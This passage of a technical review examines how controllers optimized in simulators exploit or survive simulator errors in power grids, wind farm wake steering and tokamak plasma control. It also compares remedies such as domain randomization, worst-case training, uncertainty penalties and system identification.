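The untrained model is an imperfect baseline because it also passes its decisions to an optimizer with a simplified model, so some of its own increase may come from exploitation. End-to-end RL doesn't use that optimizer, and its results varied by several hundred between training runs, more than its small lead in the training simulator. He and colleagues did not add losses, voltages and network limits one at a time, so it is unclear which omission mattered most.

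Results from their second task, controlling traffic on motorway ramps, support the same interpretation. End-to-end RL let through the most vehicles in the simple traffic model, 1,126 more than the untrained language model. In a detailed simulator of individual vehicles, that lead shrank to 408, while the other two trained controllers kept or extended their leads over the untrained language model.

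### Models and live grids

OpenDSS and the AC equations are models too, and real grids sometimes behave differently from the models their operators use. *Learning-Based Augmentation and Adaptation for Grid Sim-to-Real Model Discrepancy* (Mukherjee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to large data centres, parameters that drift over time, and new solar and battery inverters with proprietary controls. It cites oscillations on real grids that simulations did not always reproduce, as reported by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards.

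One possible modeling error is too much damping. Mukherjee and colleagues simulate 20 connected generators, first with strong damping and then with one-eighth of that damping and weaker connections. The disturbance dies out in about three seconds in the first case but continues well past eight seconds in the second. A controller tuned in the first model could react hard and fast with little harm, but the same reactions might keep the second system swinging.

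One proposal is to keep the operator's model and train a neural network to predict the model's errors from recorded disturbances. The tests use a 68-bus benchmark in which the "actual" grid is another simulation. They show that the method can learn a known difference between two models, but they do not measure the errors of any operator's model.

None of these studies traces a failure on a live grid to a simulator error that an optimized controller exploited. The oscillation reports come closest, but they show only that the models were wrong, not that an optimizer exploited the errors. Incident investigations by grid companies and regulators are a better place to look for such a case than research papers about models.

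The lack of a documented case in this research is weak evidence that exploitation is rare. Operators repair DC plans before using them, which may catch the worst errors, and RL controllers have had little chance to fail on real grids because nobody lets them act there. A small exploited error might raise costs by only a per cent or so, which an operator could easily attribute to weather or demand.

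## Wind farms and fusion devices: optimized controllers in physical trials

Grid operators rarely let an experimental controller act on a live network, but some wind farm operators and fusion laboratories have run real equipment with controllers optimized in simulation. Their trials show how much of the improvement seen in simulation also occurs on real equipment.

### Steering wakes past the turbines behind

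A wind turbine leaves a wake of slow, turbulent air, and any turbine in that wake produces less power. Operators normally point every turbine straight into the wind. In wake steering, they turn the upstream turbines slightly away from it, which pushes the wakes sideways so that they miss some of the turbines downstream. The turned turbines usually lose some output. By a common rule of thumb, output falls with the cube of the cosine of the angle, so a 20-degree turn reduces it by about 17 per cent. The farm's total output rises only if the downstream turbines gain more than the turned ones lose.

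Engineers choose the angles by optimizing in a wake model. Mole and Laizet (2024), in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimisation of Wind Farm Wake Steering*, describe several, of which the Jensen model is the simplest. At a distance x behind a turbine with rotor diameter D, it gives

fraction of wind speed lost = 2a / (1 + 2kx/D)²

where a measures how strongly the rotor slows the air and k how quickly the wake widens. With a = 1/3 and k = 0.05, a turbine seven diameters behind another loses 23 per cent of its wind speed. Power rises roughly with the cube of wind speed, so it produces about 46 per cent of what the front turbine does. With k = 0.04 it produces only 38 per cent.

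The models used for steering are smoother and include the sideways deflection, but they are still fast. Mole and Laizet's model took 1.5 milliseconds to evaluate two turbines, while a large-eddy simulation, which computes the larger swirls of air directly, took more than 12 minutes on 126 processor cores.

### Predicted gains in simple and detailed models

Mole and Laizet optimized the steering angles for a row of ten turbines, laid out as at the Horns Rev wind farm off Denmark, with the wind blowing straight along the row. The wake model predicted 22.1 per cent more power than without steering, but a large-eddy simulation of the same angles gave a gain of 30.5 per cent. Because the wake model's prediction for its best plan was too low, the exploited part of the plan's advantage was negative, at −8.4 percentage points.

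The model overestimated the output of the second, third and fourth turbines, which made the plan look better at those turbines than it was. But it underestimated the output of the last six, probably because it leaves out some of the ways turbulent wakes interact.

Underestimates can also lead to a worse plan. A search that used both models turned the front turbine by 35.8 degrees instead of 26.5 and reached a gain of 33.8 per cent in the large-eddy simulation. That figure is probably a little too high, because it is the best of 26 noisy runs. In a smaller test with two turbines, two searches tried the same angle, and the large-eddy simulation gave a gain of 0.9 per cent in one and 1.5 per cent in the other. The wake model had predicted 2.0 per cent for its best angle in that test, against at most 1.5 per cent in the large-eddy simulation, but with so much noise the difference is too small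 to count as exploitation.

The large gains at Horns Rev apply only when the wind blows along a row of turbines. Gains over a full year, with wind from all directions, are much smaller. Studies with wake models had predicted 1.10 to 1.28 per cent more energy a year for the Princess Amalia Wind Park, a farm of 60 turbines off the Dutch coast. A later study of the same farm, *Predicting the benefit of wake steering on the annual energy production* (van der Hoek, Doekemeijer and colleagues, 2020), accounted for the wind direction constantly shifting by a few degrees. It used angles that worked well on average over five neighbouring directions, and its wake model predicted a gain of only 0.34 per cent.

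They also ran 50 sets of conditions in a large-eddy simulation with a shifting wind. At times the steered wakes blew straight into other turbines and the farm lost power. The combined estimate still rose to 0.60 per cent, possibly because their wake model left out how a steered wake helps deflect the wakes further downwind.

Assuming that the wind is steady makes steering look better than it is, because only a steered farm depends on sending its wakes to a particular place. The earlier plans may therefore have exploited this error. The comparison does not show whether they did, because van der Hoek and colleagues also modelled a different turbine and allowed it to turn in only one direction, so they were evaluating different plans.

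### Errors of ten per cent and gains of one

Siguenza-Alvarado, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing engineering wake models against operational data*, compared four combinations of wake models with measurements from Lillgrund, a farm of 48 turbines off southern Sweden. The measurements covered fourteen ten-minute periods, in seven of which one turbine was deliberately turned 16 to 24 degrees away from the wind. Two of the four combinations generally predicted the farm's total power to within 10 per cent. Across all four, the errors ranged from −13 to +30 per cent.

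The predicted totals for the whole farm also looked more accurate than the predictions for individual turbines. In one steering period, most of the models were off by an average of about 10 per cent per turbine, but every model came within 5 per cent for the whole farm because overestimates and underestimates offset each other.

An error of 10 per cent is about ten times a typical yearly gain from steering. The models can still be useful, because the predicted gain compares two predictions from the same model. Let g be the true gain, e_s the model's relative error with steering and e_b its relative error without. The predicted gain ĝ then satisfies

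1 + ĝ = (1 + g)(1 + e_s) / (1 + e_b)

Suppose the true gain from steering is 1 per cent. If the model overestimates the power by 10 per cent both with and without steering, the errors cancel and it predicts the gain correctly. If it instead overestimates the power with steering by 11 per cent, it predicts a gain of 1.9 per cent, and if by 9 per cent, a gain of 0.1 per cent. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 per cent, their correlation would have to be about 0.999 for the typical error in the predicted gain to be half a percentage point.

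Some errors cancel almost completely. For instance, a wrong incoming wind speed affects both predictions in much the same way. An error in how far a turned turbine deflects its wake does not cancel, because it has no effect unless turbines are turned. An optimizer can exploit this second kind of error through its choice of angles. During one period at Lillgrund, the measured wake had moved to the opposite side from the predicted one, perhaps because the wind direction varied across the farm.

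The Lillgrund data cannot show how well the errors cancel, because Siguenza-Alvarado and colleagues had no measured gain to compare with a predicted one. Most of the steering periods had winds above 11 m/s, while the periods without steering had winds of 7 to 9 m/s.

### Trials on working wind farms

In a trial in northwest India, Howland, Bas Quesada and colleagues (2022) checked wake deflection before relying on it. In *Collective wind farm operation based on a predictive model*, they fitted their wake model only to data from ordinary operation. This corrects errors common to steered and unsteered operation but does not test the effect of steering. From February to April 2020, they therefore held the front turbine of a group of three at fixed angles between −25 and 25 degrees for an hour at a time, regardless of the wind.

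Most of these settings were deliberately poor. Testing only the model's preferred plan could have shown that the plan beat ordinary operation, but not that the model had found the best angle. With the wind from the north, turning the front turbine 20 degrees one way raised the three turbines' combined power by 28.6 per cent, and turning it 20 degrees the other way lowered their combined power by 5.1 per cent. The model's predictions for individual turbines were close to the measurements in both cases. In five of six wind directions, its predicted best angle was within 5 degrees of the best measured angle.

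In a second trial the next winter, the turbines followed the model's plan. They switched between steering and ordinary operation every two and a half hours, so that both methods ran in similar weather. The table gives the energy gained, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Wind speed | Wind directions with steering | All wind directions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 m/s | 2.7% ± 0.8 | 1.0% ± 0.6 |
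| All speeds | 1.0% ± 0.5 | 0.3% ± 0.3 |

Across all winds, the gain is barely distinguishable from zero. One reason is that strong winds produce much of the energy but leave little wake loss to recover. Another is that the second turbine lost energy at 8 to 10 m/s when it was turned while standing in a wake. The plan relied on a part of the model that the first trial had not tested, since that trial turned only the front turbine and its analysis covered winds of around 7 m/s.

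Other field results are similar. RES, a renewable energy company that developed its own steering controller, reports in *Wake steering at scale* (2026) a preliminary gain of 0.6 per cent on a commercial farm of 21 turbines, against a target of 1 per cent. In an Italian trial, *Field experiment for open-loop yaw-based wake steering* (2021), the wake model captured the general trends in the measurements but not the details. Steering can evidently produce real gains, but they are so small that a modest simulator error, if exploited, could cancel them.

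### A tokamak controller trained only in simulation

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields confine a plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it hold its heat but makes it unstable, so the controller must adjust the magnetic coils constantly.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks entirely in simulation, then ran them without further tuning on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. A conventional controller started each plasma. The network then took over, reading 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and setting the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. In the most unstable plasma, a small vertical shift could grow almost threefold in 0.7 milliseconds, which left time for only about seven control actions.

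For the basic tests, the team considered it reasonable to keep the plasma current within 5 kiloamperes (kA) of its target and the boundary within 2 cm. The table gives the root-mean-square errors on the real machine.

| Plasma | Error in current | Error in boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence of growing, moving and reshaping | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Strongly stretched | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape planned for the ITER tokamak, with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
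| Reversed D shape ("negative triangularity") | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over several points | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

All the errors are within those limits. No instrument measures the boundary directly, so the team reconstructed it from magnetic measurements, a method typically accurate to about 1 cm. In another experiment, a controller kept two separate plasmas in the chamber for a fifth of a second.

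### Learned-region avoidance

The simulator calculates the balance of forces in the plasma and the currents in the coils and chamber walls, but not how heat and current spread through the plasma. Degrave and colleagues represented these effects with a few parameters, which they varied between training runs within ranges taken from earlier experiments (a form of domain randomization). They also added delays, sensor noise and voltage offsets based on measurements of the real equipment.

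The researchers knew that the simulator was still poor under certain conditions, so they trained the controller to avoid them, a technique they called "learned-region avoidance". Some reward terms lowered the reward under such conditions. In other cases, the simulation stopped as soon as the plasma or the coils reached a forbidden condition, and the controller received a large penalty. The same stopping rules enforced operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil.

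A power supply on TCV can get stuck and deliver no current for a while if the controller asks for too little voltage when the current in a coil changes direction. The simulator represented the supplies only by delays and offsets. The team added a reward term that discouraged currents near zero instead of modelling the fault. The controller learned to raise the voltage when a current changed direction, which avoided stuck coils on the real machine.

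This method requires engineers to know where the simulator fails, but not how to correct it. For the invented machine whose simulator leaves out breakdowns, subtracting 0.5 points for every step at full speed would lower the full-speed controller's simulated return from 100 to 50. The optimizer would then choose normal speed, which returns 60, and nobody would have to estimate the chance of a breakdown. But if the real machine never broke down, the penalty would give up 40 points for nothing.

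Degrave and colleagues do not claim that their controllers are safe under all conditions. Training discouraged disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly escapes control, but could not rule them out. The researchers recommend a simpler backup controller or an automatic shutdown system for machines that cannot tolerate certain disruptions. They also warn that a more powerful controller with a memory of past measurements might become too specialized to the simulator.

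### Better in simulation, worse on the machine

In a follow-up, *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) tried to make the controllers more accurate. The original reward reached its maximum once the plasma's boundary was within about half a centimetre of its target. They tested a stricter reward that kept increasing until the error reached zero. The table shows the average boundary error when the controllers had to hold a simple plasma steady for one second.

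| Controller | Error in simulation | Error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated training and stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

As in the village hall, optimizing harder helped at first and then did harm. The updated training reduced the error both in simulation and on TCV. Adding the stricter reward then halved the error in simulation but increased it on TCV. The controller with the stricter reward was 0.17 cm better than the updated controller in simulation and 0.17 cm worse on TCV, so the simulator's errors shifted the comparison by 0.34 cm in favor of the stricter reward.

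This is weak evidence on its own, because the table compares single discharges and the difference on TCV is small relative to the accuracy of the reconstruction. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training and that the stricter controller handled this less well. That controller's error was low at first and grew during the discharge. If they are right, the controller was fragile, like the ones on the balancing rigs, rather than dependent on a simulator error that made the task easier. Running both controllers in simulation at the higher resistance would test this.

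Results were mixed on a harder task, the snowflake plasma, whose boundary has two crossing points, called X-points, that the controller has to bring close together. The stricter reward reduced the error in their position from 3.46 to 0.27 cm in simulation and from 3.66 to 1.74 cm on TCV, so about 60 per cent of the simulated improvement carried over. But the plasma began to oscillate vertically, and the controller lost control of it 0.58 seconds after taking over. The 1.74 cm figure covers only the time before that, so it overstates how well the controller performed.

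Tracey and colleagues conclude that better simulated results may be necessary for better real ones but are not always sufficient. They see little to gain from further reducing the simulated error in the simple task.

To speed up training, the team split long discharges into pieces and trained controllers on them in parallel. The coil currents were reset between pieces, and the team anticipated that a controller could learn to drive the coils too hard near the end of each piece because the reset would erase the consequences. Some of the simulators always ran the whole discharge, where this shortcut would bring no advantage. The team saw no sign of the problem in simulation or in a test on the TCV tokamak.

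### Plasmas outside the training range

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, in a simulator that also calculates how heat spreads through the plasma. These controllers set commands for 18 coils 4,000 times a second. They too worked from the first discharge without further tuning.

The first controllers trained on plasmas that had no outside heating and cooled during each run. On the machine, their errors in the plasma's shape and centre stayed below 2 cm when the pressure was low and grew as heating raised the pressure. One controller had trained with only short bursts of heating at 2 megawatts. It kept control under continuous heating at 7.5 megawatts, but with larger errors, which disappeared when the heating stopped. Another ran for three seconds, although its training runs had lasted at most one. It held the centre of the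 plasma in place, but the outer edge moved noticeably closer to the wall. Performance therefore declined gradually outside the training range.

For a second group of controllers, the team kept the temperature and density constant during each training run but varied them widely between runs. The errors of these controllers did not grow with pressure in the conditions tested. The wider range may explain this, but these controllers also trained on different reference plasmas and more data.

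In 11 discharges, the second group still typically placed the X-point about 4 cm off its target vertically, though within 0.4 cm horizontally. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the vertical error to the current near the plasma's edge, whose exact distribution they did not control in training. The controller works from raw magnetic readings and learned in simulation which readings correspond to the right shape. If the edge current changes that relationship, the controller can hold the X-point steadily in the wrong place without detecting an error. This looks like an ordinary loss of accuracy, since nothing suggests that leaving the distribution uncontrolled gave these controllers an advantage over others in simulation.

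### Knowing where the model fails

Dann and colleagues wrote that a learning algorithm "inevitably" discovers a simulator's tiniest inaccuracies. The tokamak trials are evidence against a strong version of that claim, because several controllers trained only in simulation reached their targets on the first attempt. However, successful trials are more likely to be published, so the published trials do not show how often such controllers succeed.

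The teams prepared for the weaknesses they knew about, such as stuck power supplies and coil currents that reset between training pieces. The controllers on TCV used several precautions at once, so it is hard to say how much each one contributed. Larger errors tended to appear in conditions that training or earlier tests had not covered well, such as high plasma pressure at DIII-D or, in India, a turned turbine in the wake of another.

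Much of this knowledge came from operating the machines. Degrave and colleagues suggest using their method to evaluate new tokamak designs before anyone builds them. They point out that the basic equations hold for all present tokamaks, which is a good reason to expect a simulator to be broadly right about a new one. But engineers could not have learned from the equations that TCV's power supplies get stuck, and an unbuilt tokamak has no operating record in which to find such faults.

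## Countermeasures and how well they work

A search can exploit a simulator's error only if it can reach the error and score higher by relying on it. Engineers can therefore correct the error, keep the search away from it, or change how training is scored so that relying on the error no longer helps. Experiments that vary one remedy at a time show how much each contributes.

### Domain randomization

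Domain randomization changes the training score to the average return over many versions of the simulator, so a controller that relies on a single parameter value risks a lower score. For example, if a movement gains 20 points at one of ten equally likely friction values but loses 5 at each of the others, it loses 2.5 points on average, and training drops it. If it gained 50 points at the one value, it would gain half a point on average, and training would keep it. Averaging does not reduce the gain from exploiting an error that all the versions share, such as missing walls, because the movement gains in every version.

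*Crossing the Gap* (Valassakis, Ding and Johns, 2020) tested this on a robot arm that had to reach a point, push a block to a target, or slide a block to a target by tilting a plate. It compared a fixed simulator, a simulator with up to 67 randomized parameters, and a fixed simulator that pushed the arm and the block with small random forces at every time step. The table shows success rates for controllers without memory, first in simulation and then on the real arm.

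| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed simulator | 100%, 19% | 100%, 19% | 100%, 0% |
| Randomized parameters | 99%, 62% | 55%, 33% | 40%, 0% |
| Random forces | 100%, 86% | 100%, 81% | 78%, 14% |

Randomizing the simulator's parameters clearly helped with reaching. Random forces did at least as well on every task, and Valassakis and colleagues tuned them in a few hours, whereas the parameter ranges took several days. They conclude only that random forces are no worse, and the real-world success rates come from just 21 runs per controller for reaching and pushing and seven for sliding. One possible reason random forces work is that nobody has to guess which parameter is wrong. But the forces average zero, so they are a poor substitute for an effect that always acts in the same direction, such as cold walls drawing heat from the air.

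Valassakis and colleagues also trained controllers with a memory of past measurements, which could in principle identify which version of the simulator they were in and adapt. With randomized parameters, these controllers succeeded in 99 per cent of simulated reaching runs but only 14 per cent of real ones. The team suggests that the runs, which lasted six to eight seconds, were too short for the controllers to learn much about the system. Memory might also undo the protection that averaging over versions gives, because a controller that can recognize a version can use a movement only in the versions where it works.

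*Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) warns that wider ranges can produce overcautious controllers that do worse on the real robot. Some methods widen or narrow the ranges automatically, based on how well the controller performs at their edges. But as *Physical AI* (2026) points out, these methods still vary only the parameters that somebody selected. Muratore and colleagues' stopping rule has the same limit, because it concerns the number of simulator versions, not what they leave out.

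### Training for the worst case

Averaging tolerates a disaster if it is rare enough. Worst-case training instead judges each controller by the version in which it does worst:

max over controllers, min over versions, of J(π, ξ)

This is also a game, but the opponent picks the simulator. Suppose the village hall's engineer does not know whether the walls matter, and trains with one version of the simulator that has walls and one that does not. The two-hour start has the best worst-case score of the three starting times in the earlier table, at −20. The 54-minute start scores −49 in the version with walls. Training on the average score would still favour the 54-minute start if fewer than about 9 per cent of the versions had walls.

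The two-hour start does 3 points worse than the 54-minute start if the walls turn out not to matter, but 29 points better if they do.

The more pessimistic the list of versions, the more worst-case training lowers performance on ordinary days. If the list includes an unlikely version with walls in which the heater delivers only half its power, the hall in that version is far too cold no matter when the heater starts. But the three-hour start scores −81 there and the two-hour start −83, so worst-case training switches to three hours. On an ordinary day, with walls and the heater at full power, that choice scores −28 instead of −20. A common compromise is to train on the worst tenth of the versions instead of the single worst. Neither approach protects against an error that every version shares.

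### Penalties for uncertainty

An uncertainty penalty lowers the reward wherever the simulator is likely to be wrong. Learned-region avoidance on the TCV tokamak did this for conditions that the engineers named in advance. With learned simulators, a program can estimate the danger itself. It trains several networks on the same recordings and measures how much their predictions disagree. If u(s, a) is the disagreement about what follows action a in state s, the search maximizes the total of

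r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where the weight λ sets how much caution costs.

The argument for this, from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, builds on the simulation lemma. With rewards between 0 and R, a one-step error of ε can add at most γεR/(1 − γ) to the simulated return. Now let u be at least as large as the true error everywhere, and set λ = γR/(1 − γ). The penalty then removes at least as much as the errors could have added, so

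J_real(π) ≥ E_sim[ r̃₀ + γr̃₁ + γ²r̃₂ + … ]

Maximizing the right-hand side raises a guaranteed minimum for the real return. The guarantee holds for every system that differs from the simulator by no more than u, so the penalty resembles worst-case training but doesn't require a list of simulator versions.

It also limits how much real return can be lost through caution. Let U(π) be the discounted total of u along controller π's simulated path. The penalized return of π is at least J_real(π) − 2λU(π), because the simulator may underestimate π's return by up to λU(π) and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. The search picks the controller with the highest penalized return, so the chosen controller's real return is at least J_real(π) − 2λU(π) for every π. It can therefore do only a little worse than any controller that stays where the simulator is accurate, but the search may miss a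 much better controller that goes elsewhere.

In the example of the invented machine that breaks down at full speed, the method leads to the better choice but uses a much larger penalty than it needs. The error at full speed is 0.01 and the weight from the theory is 99, so the penalty is 0.99 per step. This lowers the return for full speed from 100 to 1, and the search chooses normal speed, which returns 60. The real return at full speed is 50.3, so the bound of 1 is very loose. Any weight above 40 would have led to the same choice.

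But disagreement is only a stand-in for the error. If the operators' log contains no breakdown, every network trained on it will probably predict that full speed is safe. The networks then agree, so u is close to zero, and the search runs the machine at full speed unless the weight on u is enormous. Training 50 networks instead of five would not help.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured how closely disagreement follows error in a published set of five networks for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 predicted steps, but it was much too small as an estimate of their size. One step ahead, only 16 per cent of errors fell within one standard deviation of the networks' predictions, compared with 68 per cent for a correct normal estimate. After 100 steps, only 4.6 per cent did.

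One cause is that the five networks share 89 per cent of their parameters, so they can disagree only about information that the shared part passes on. Networks that Singh trained separately did better but still understated their errors. Disagreement between networks can reflect uncertainty about their parameters, but not a fault in the form of model they all share.

A larger weight can make up for a disagreement that is too small by a constant factor, but it does not correct for large errors being more common than the disagreement implies. After Singh rescaled the disagreement to fit typical errors at 100 steps, 84 per cent of errors lay within two standard deviations instead of 95. Those measurements also come from ordinary trotting, whereas an optimized controller may go where the networks are both confident and wrong. Singh trained no controllers, so the effect on their performance is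 unknown.

Small weights let the ANYmal D controllers described earlier exploit their network. But in *Offline Robotic World Model*, an earlier version of that study, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) found that with weights of 2 or more, the robot stood still or made small, useless movements. They could find the right weight only by testing the controllers outside the network. They also trained a controller on about an hour of recordings from the physical robot. A video shows it running on the robot, but the paper gives no measurements of its performance.

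Yu and colleagues compared their method with a nearly identical one that has no penalty, using a standard set of simulated robots. They based the penalty on the largest spread that any of the networks predicted for its own next state, rather than on disagreement between the networks. This spread is not guaranteed to exceed the error. The penalized method did better on 11 of 12 sets of recordings. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, a running robot's score rose from 9.7 without the penalty to 63.3 with it on one set, while a hopping robot's score fell from 56.0 to 23.7 on another. Results varied widely between training runs. The improvement also may not reflect less exploitation of simulator errors, because Sims and colleagues later traced much of the benefit of such penalties on this benchmark to a fault in the learning algorithm.

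### Correcting the simulator with real data

System identification adjusts a simulator's parameters until its motion matches recordings of the real machine. Rizvi and Tomar compared it with domain randomization on a pendulum in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026). A second simulator, with a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, stood in for the real pendulum, and the engineer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. Returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

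| Training | Return on the "real" pendulum |
|---|---|
| Initial guess, no measurements | −771 |
| Wide range that includes the true values | −749 |
| Estimate from 10 measured runs | −344 |
| Estimate from 50 measured runs | −337 |

Measurements from ten runs closed almost the whole gap, while randomizing over the wide range barely narrowed it. Adding 50 per cent randomization around the measured estimate lowered the return by 165 to 198 points. A controller trained for every plausible pendulum was mediocre on the actual one, though Rizvi and Tomar add that it may also have needed longer training. The test favours measurement because the two simulators used the same equations, so there was no structural error. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more valuable where structural errors exist, but they did not test this.

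In *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison on a small real drone, the Crazyflie. A controller trained with their measured values for four parameters flew the drone along a figure-eight with an average error of 2.8 cm. They then changed one parameter at a time, either randomizing it by up to 30 per cent or setting it 30 per cent too high.

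| Parameter | Measured value, randomized | 30% too high | 30% too high, randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 6.6 cm | failed | failed |
| Thrust coefficient | 5.0 cm | 10.7 cm | 3.5 cm |
| Inertia | 5.3 cm | 4.1 cm | 4.6 cm |
| Motor response time | 5.7 cm | 3.6 cm | 4.4 cm |

Randomizing a parameter that had been measured accurately made tracking worse every time. Randomization greatly reduced the harm from a wrong thrust coefficient, which determines how much lift a given rotor speed produces. It did not compensate for a wrong mass, even though the randomized range extended just low enough to include the true value. The small differences in the table may be noise, since each figure comes from a single trained controller.

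No parameter setting can remove a structural error, but a learned residual sometimes can. This is a network that predicts the difference between the simulator and the machine:

predicted next state = simulator's next state + network's correction

Golemo, Ali Taïga and colleagues, in *Sim-to-Real Transfer with Neural-Augmented Robot Simulation* (2018), used this method on a cheap robot arm with loose joints. They trained the network on about half an hour of recorded random movements. The task was to touch a moving shield, held by a second arm, as often as possible in ten seconds. On the real arm, controllers trained in the corrected simulator did significantly better than those trained in the original simulator, and also beat those trained in a network that replaced the simulator entirely. The replacement network fitted the recordings well, but its small errors built up over a run. The corrected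 simulator still had its physics equations where there was little data.

Jiang and Tan (2021), in *Learning an Accurate Physics Simulator via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulator that keeps its equations of motion but lets a network set quantities such as friction and motor strength according to the robot's state. For example, a motor can get weaker at high speed. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish simulated motion from recorded motion, and the first network earns a reward for motion that the discriminator classifies as recorded. With less than ten minutes of recordings, a controller retrained in this simulator walked much better on a soft floor and outperformed controllers trained with domain randomization. The soft floor was in another simulator because the team had little access to robots in 2020.

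Any such correction is reliable only for the conditions in its data. After the correction, the search produces a new controller, which may visit different states. O'Hagan's machine, which loses more work to friction at high effort, is a simple example. A straight line fitted at efforts up to 2 predicts an output of 3.63 at an effort of 6. If a search for maximum output raises the effort to 6 and the engineer refits the line to data between 2 and 6, the prediction drops to 3.17. The first line was accurate at the low efforts used to fit it but overestimated the output at an effort of 6.

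Golemo and colleagues saw this in a simulated task in which an arm had to hit a ball towards a target. Their data came from random movements that rarely touched the ball, so the network had little information about hits. The resulting controller hit the ball in the right direction but too softly. In the *WoVR* experiments described earlier, new recordings of the old controller increased the video network's usefulness far less than the same number of recordings of the improved controller.

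Aljalbout and colleagues' general recipe ends with adjusting the simulator to match the controller's real performance and training again. This cycle can reasonably stop when the latest controller's real return matches its simulated return. Until then, each controller run on the real machine may still be exploiting a simulator error, so the first trials should be short and closely supervised.

### Limiting the search

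If engineers cannot correct a simulator error, they can restrict the search to controllers that are less likely to trigger it. An obvious restriction is to limit fast, jerky commands, because simulators often model motors as more responsive than they are. Chen and colleagues note that a simulated drone controller may switch from full thrust to none between commands a hundredth of a second apart. They penalized changes between successive commands according to their size, and compared this with cutting off commands above a fixed limit. The table shows the tracking error on the real drone.

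| Limit | Slow flight | Normal | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on changes | 1.6 cm | 2.8 cm | 5.1 cm |
| Fixed cut-off | 3.5 cm | 7.7 cm | 31.0 cm |

A filter that averaged each command with the previous one failed at every speed. The penalty on abrupt changes probably did best because the controller could still make one when the benefit outweighed the penalty. The penalty's weight needed tuning, since some fast flights failed at half the chosen weight and the drone lost agility at weights above it.

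A shorter planning horizon gives errors less time to build up, as the simulation lemma showed, but the controller may then ignore distant consequences, such as a breakdown of the invented machine.

Simpler controllers have fewer ways to exploit an error. In the virtual power plant, the RL controller that set every device lost its small lead in the detailed simulator, while the one that only chose priorities kept its larger lead. On the robot arm, controllers without memory mostly did better than those with memory. Neither comparison isolates the effect of simplicity, because the controllers also differed in how they learned.

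Early stopping is the easiest limit to apply, but it is the hardest to set because simulated scores keep rising past the best stopping point. To find that point, an engineer needs trials on the machine or a second model with different faults. In the invented batch of controllers with a rare simulator fault, stopping after 100 candidates gave a better real result than going on to 1,000.

### Which parts mattered on drones and legged robots

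Simulation training has produced legged robots that cross difficult terrain and drones that beat human racing champions. Aljalbout and colleagues credit fast parallel simulation for much of the progress and describe system identification as crucial in several fields, including locomotion. For high-speed flight, researchers have also trained networks to predict aerodynamic forces that the simulator's equations miss. These successes show that robots can perform excellently in the real world despite simulator errors, but they do not show which remedies were necessary.

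In drone experiments by Chen and colleagues, their complete method had less than half the tracking error of two earlier learned controllers, though they caution that the simulators and inputs differed. Accurate measurement and the penalty on abrupt changes both made a large difference on the real drone, whereas randomization helped only after the team deliberately set the thrust coefficient 30 per cent too high.

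Randomization looks more important in *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which a drone uses a camera and motion sensors to fly through a tilted slot with 5 cm to spare on either side. It succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts at tilts of up to 60 degrees and in 27 of 30 at steeper ones. The team first used RL to train a controller that received the drone's exact position and speed, then trained a second controller to imitate the first from camera images.

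To see which kinds of randomization mattered, the researchers left out one at a time: random forces, variation in how strongly the drone responds to commands, or variation in the delay of that response. They tested the controllers on a physical drone with computer-generated images of the slot. Leaving out any one kind of randomization hardly affected the first controller. For the camera-based controller, success at tilts of 60 and 80 degrees fell significantly without random forces or without variation in the strength of the response. Varying the delay made little difference, perhaps because the real delay was only about 20 milliseconds.

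The two studies are compatible. Chen and colleagues' drone got its position and speed from an external tracking system, so it resembled the first controller, which also needed little randomization. A camera-based controller must infer its position and speed from earlier images and movements, and a mismatch between simulated and real physics distorts that inference.

The camera-based controller learned by imitation, not by searching for a high reward, so its failures look like ordinary loss of accuracy rather than exploitation. The controller trained by reward search was less sensitive to the missing randomization. However, Wu and colleagues left out only one kind of randomization at a time, and the remaining kinds may have been enough to prevent exploitation.

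The ANYmal D experiments with different penalty weights are the clearest recent comparison for legged robots. Those controllers came from a reward search, and the penalty determined whether they exploited the network or walked.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Errors it covers | Errors it misses | Real data needed | Performance given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Wrong values of the chosen parameters | Errors in every version | None, but measurements help to set the ranges | Drone error rose from 2.8 cm to between 5.0 and 6.6 cm with 30% ranges |
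| Random forces | Small disturbances from many sources | Steady effects in one direction | A few runs to set the size of the forces | In simulation, sliding success fell from 100% to 78% |
| Worst-case training | Every version on the list, however rare | Errors missing from the list | None, but measurements can shorten the list | 3 to 8 points in the village hall, more with a more pessimistic list |
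| Uncertainty penalty | Errors where the networks disagree | Errors the networks share | Enough to train the networks, about an hour for ANYmal D | Little at the right weight; at a high weight the robot barely moves |
| System identification | Wrong parameter values | Structural errors | About 10 runs for the simulated pendulum | None directly |
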